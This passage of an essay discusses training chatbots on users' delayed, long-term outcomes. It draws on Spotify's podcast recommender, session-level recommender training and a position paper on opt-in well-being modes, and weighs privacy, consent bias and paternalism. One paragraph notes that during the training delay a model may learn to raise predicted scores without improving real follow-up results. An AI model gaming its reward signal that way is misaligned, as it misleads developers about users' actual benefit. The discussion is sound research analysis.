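Recommender systems, which choose what to show people next, are ahead of chatbots here. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes how Spotify recommends new podcasts by predicting how many days listeners will return to them over two months. Waiting 60 days for every result would be too slow, so the system revises its prediction as each day's listening data comes in.

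In simulations based on real listening data, this method did almost as well as a system that could see all 60 days at once. A system that learned only from whether people returned on the second day kept making poor choices. Spotify tested the method over two months in a recommender that serves hundreds of millions of people, and then adopted it.

The prediction depended on complete 60-day records for older podcasts. Without them, the method did little better than waiting. A chatbot developer would also need many completed follow-ups before early signals became useful. Prediction is also harder for a chatbot, because training changes its policy to raise the reward, whereas a podcast doesn't change in response to Spotify's predictions. The 60-day records also measure engagement rather than benefit.

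Other researchers look only slightly beyond users' immediate reactions. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a recommender trained on users' feedback over a whole session. In estimates from past data, this improved results over the session more than training on immediate positive feedback did.

Work on language models is at an earlier stage. The television-shop experiment trained a chatbot on feedback given after simulated consequences. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that companies should offer at least one opt-in mode optimised for long-term well-being. They propose asking consenting users how they are days or weeks later. The answers would at first be used only to evaluate models, and then to train them once the measures have proved valid.

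They describe three kinds of training signal, each needing more resources than the last. The first scores each reply for qualities that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping a user to see another person's perspective. The second comes from a model trained to predict how an unfinished conversation will turn out. The third compares whole conversations by their later results, such as how much users regret what they did. The first two are also surrogates, so they need the same checks as users' reports.

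### Privacy, delay and paternalism

To follow up with users, a developer must keep a link between a person and a conversation, which may be about an illness or an affair. Companies that study conversations often protect users by avoiding such links. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that outside researchers receive only counts and descriptions of groups of conversations. Each study uses a separate random sample, which makes it hard to identify people by combining studies. Anthropic would reassess the risks if it supported research that follows the same users over time.

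A developer can delete the transcript once it has made the prediction, because correcting an average takes only the version, the prediction and the later outcome. Refitting the prediction requires the text, or at least a description of it, which the developer could ask separate permission to keep. The follow-up message can also do harm. If a user discussed leaving their husband, a message asking how things have gone since then should not appear on a screen the husband might see.

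Asking for consent also changes who is in the sample. If only 5% of users agree to follow-ups, the results describe only those users, and the rest may be less trusting or more distressed. Developers should ask for consent before assigning users to versions, so that the version at least doesn't affect who agrees. Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-ups raise privacy and bias problems, but point out that companies already optimise for engagement, which can affect people's lives without anyone checking how.

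The delay is easier to justify, because the policy can keep learning from quick predictions while the follow-ups for its previous version come in, so training doesn't have to stop for a month. During that month, however, users may be talking to a version that has already learned to raise the predictions without improving the follow-up results. Smaller updates would limit the damage, as would keeping some users on the older version for comparison.

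The charge of paternalism is harder to answer. If a user says a chat helped and a questionnaire a month later suggests otherwise, a developer who trains on the questionnaire is overruling the user. Well-being questionnaires also contain judgments about what makes a life go well. Someone who leaves an unhappy marriage may score worse after a month and still be glad to have left.

Anderson and colleagues answer that users should choose the long-term mode themselves, get reasons when the model disagrees with them, and be free to overrule it or switch it off. They admit that how a company presents the choice can still steer people. A developer could go further by asking users at the start what they hope will change, then asking later whether it has. The developer would ask someone who wanted to sleep better about their sleep, but might not need to follow up with someone who wanted company for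 an evening.

The later measure is usually the user's own report too, so the disagreement is between what a person said at the end of a chat and what they say after living with the results. The later answer isn't always right, since people forget and their moods change. But a user who was sure on Monday that an angry message would settle a quarrel knows more by Friday. Taking the Friday answer seriously doesn't require anyone else to decide what is good for them.
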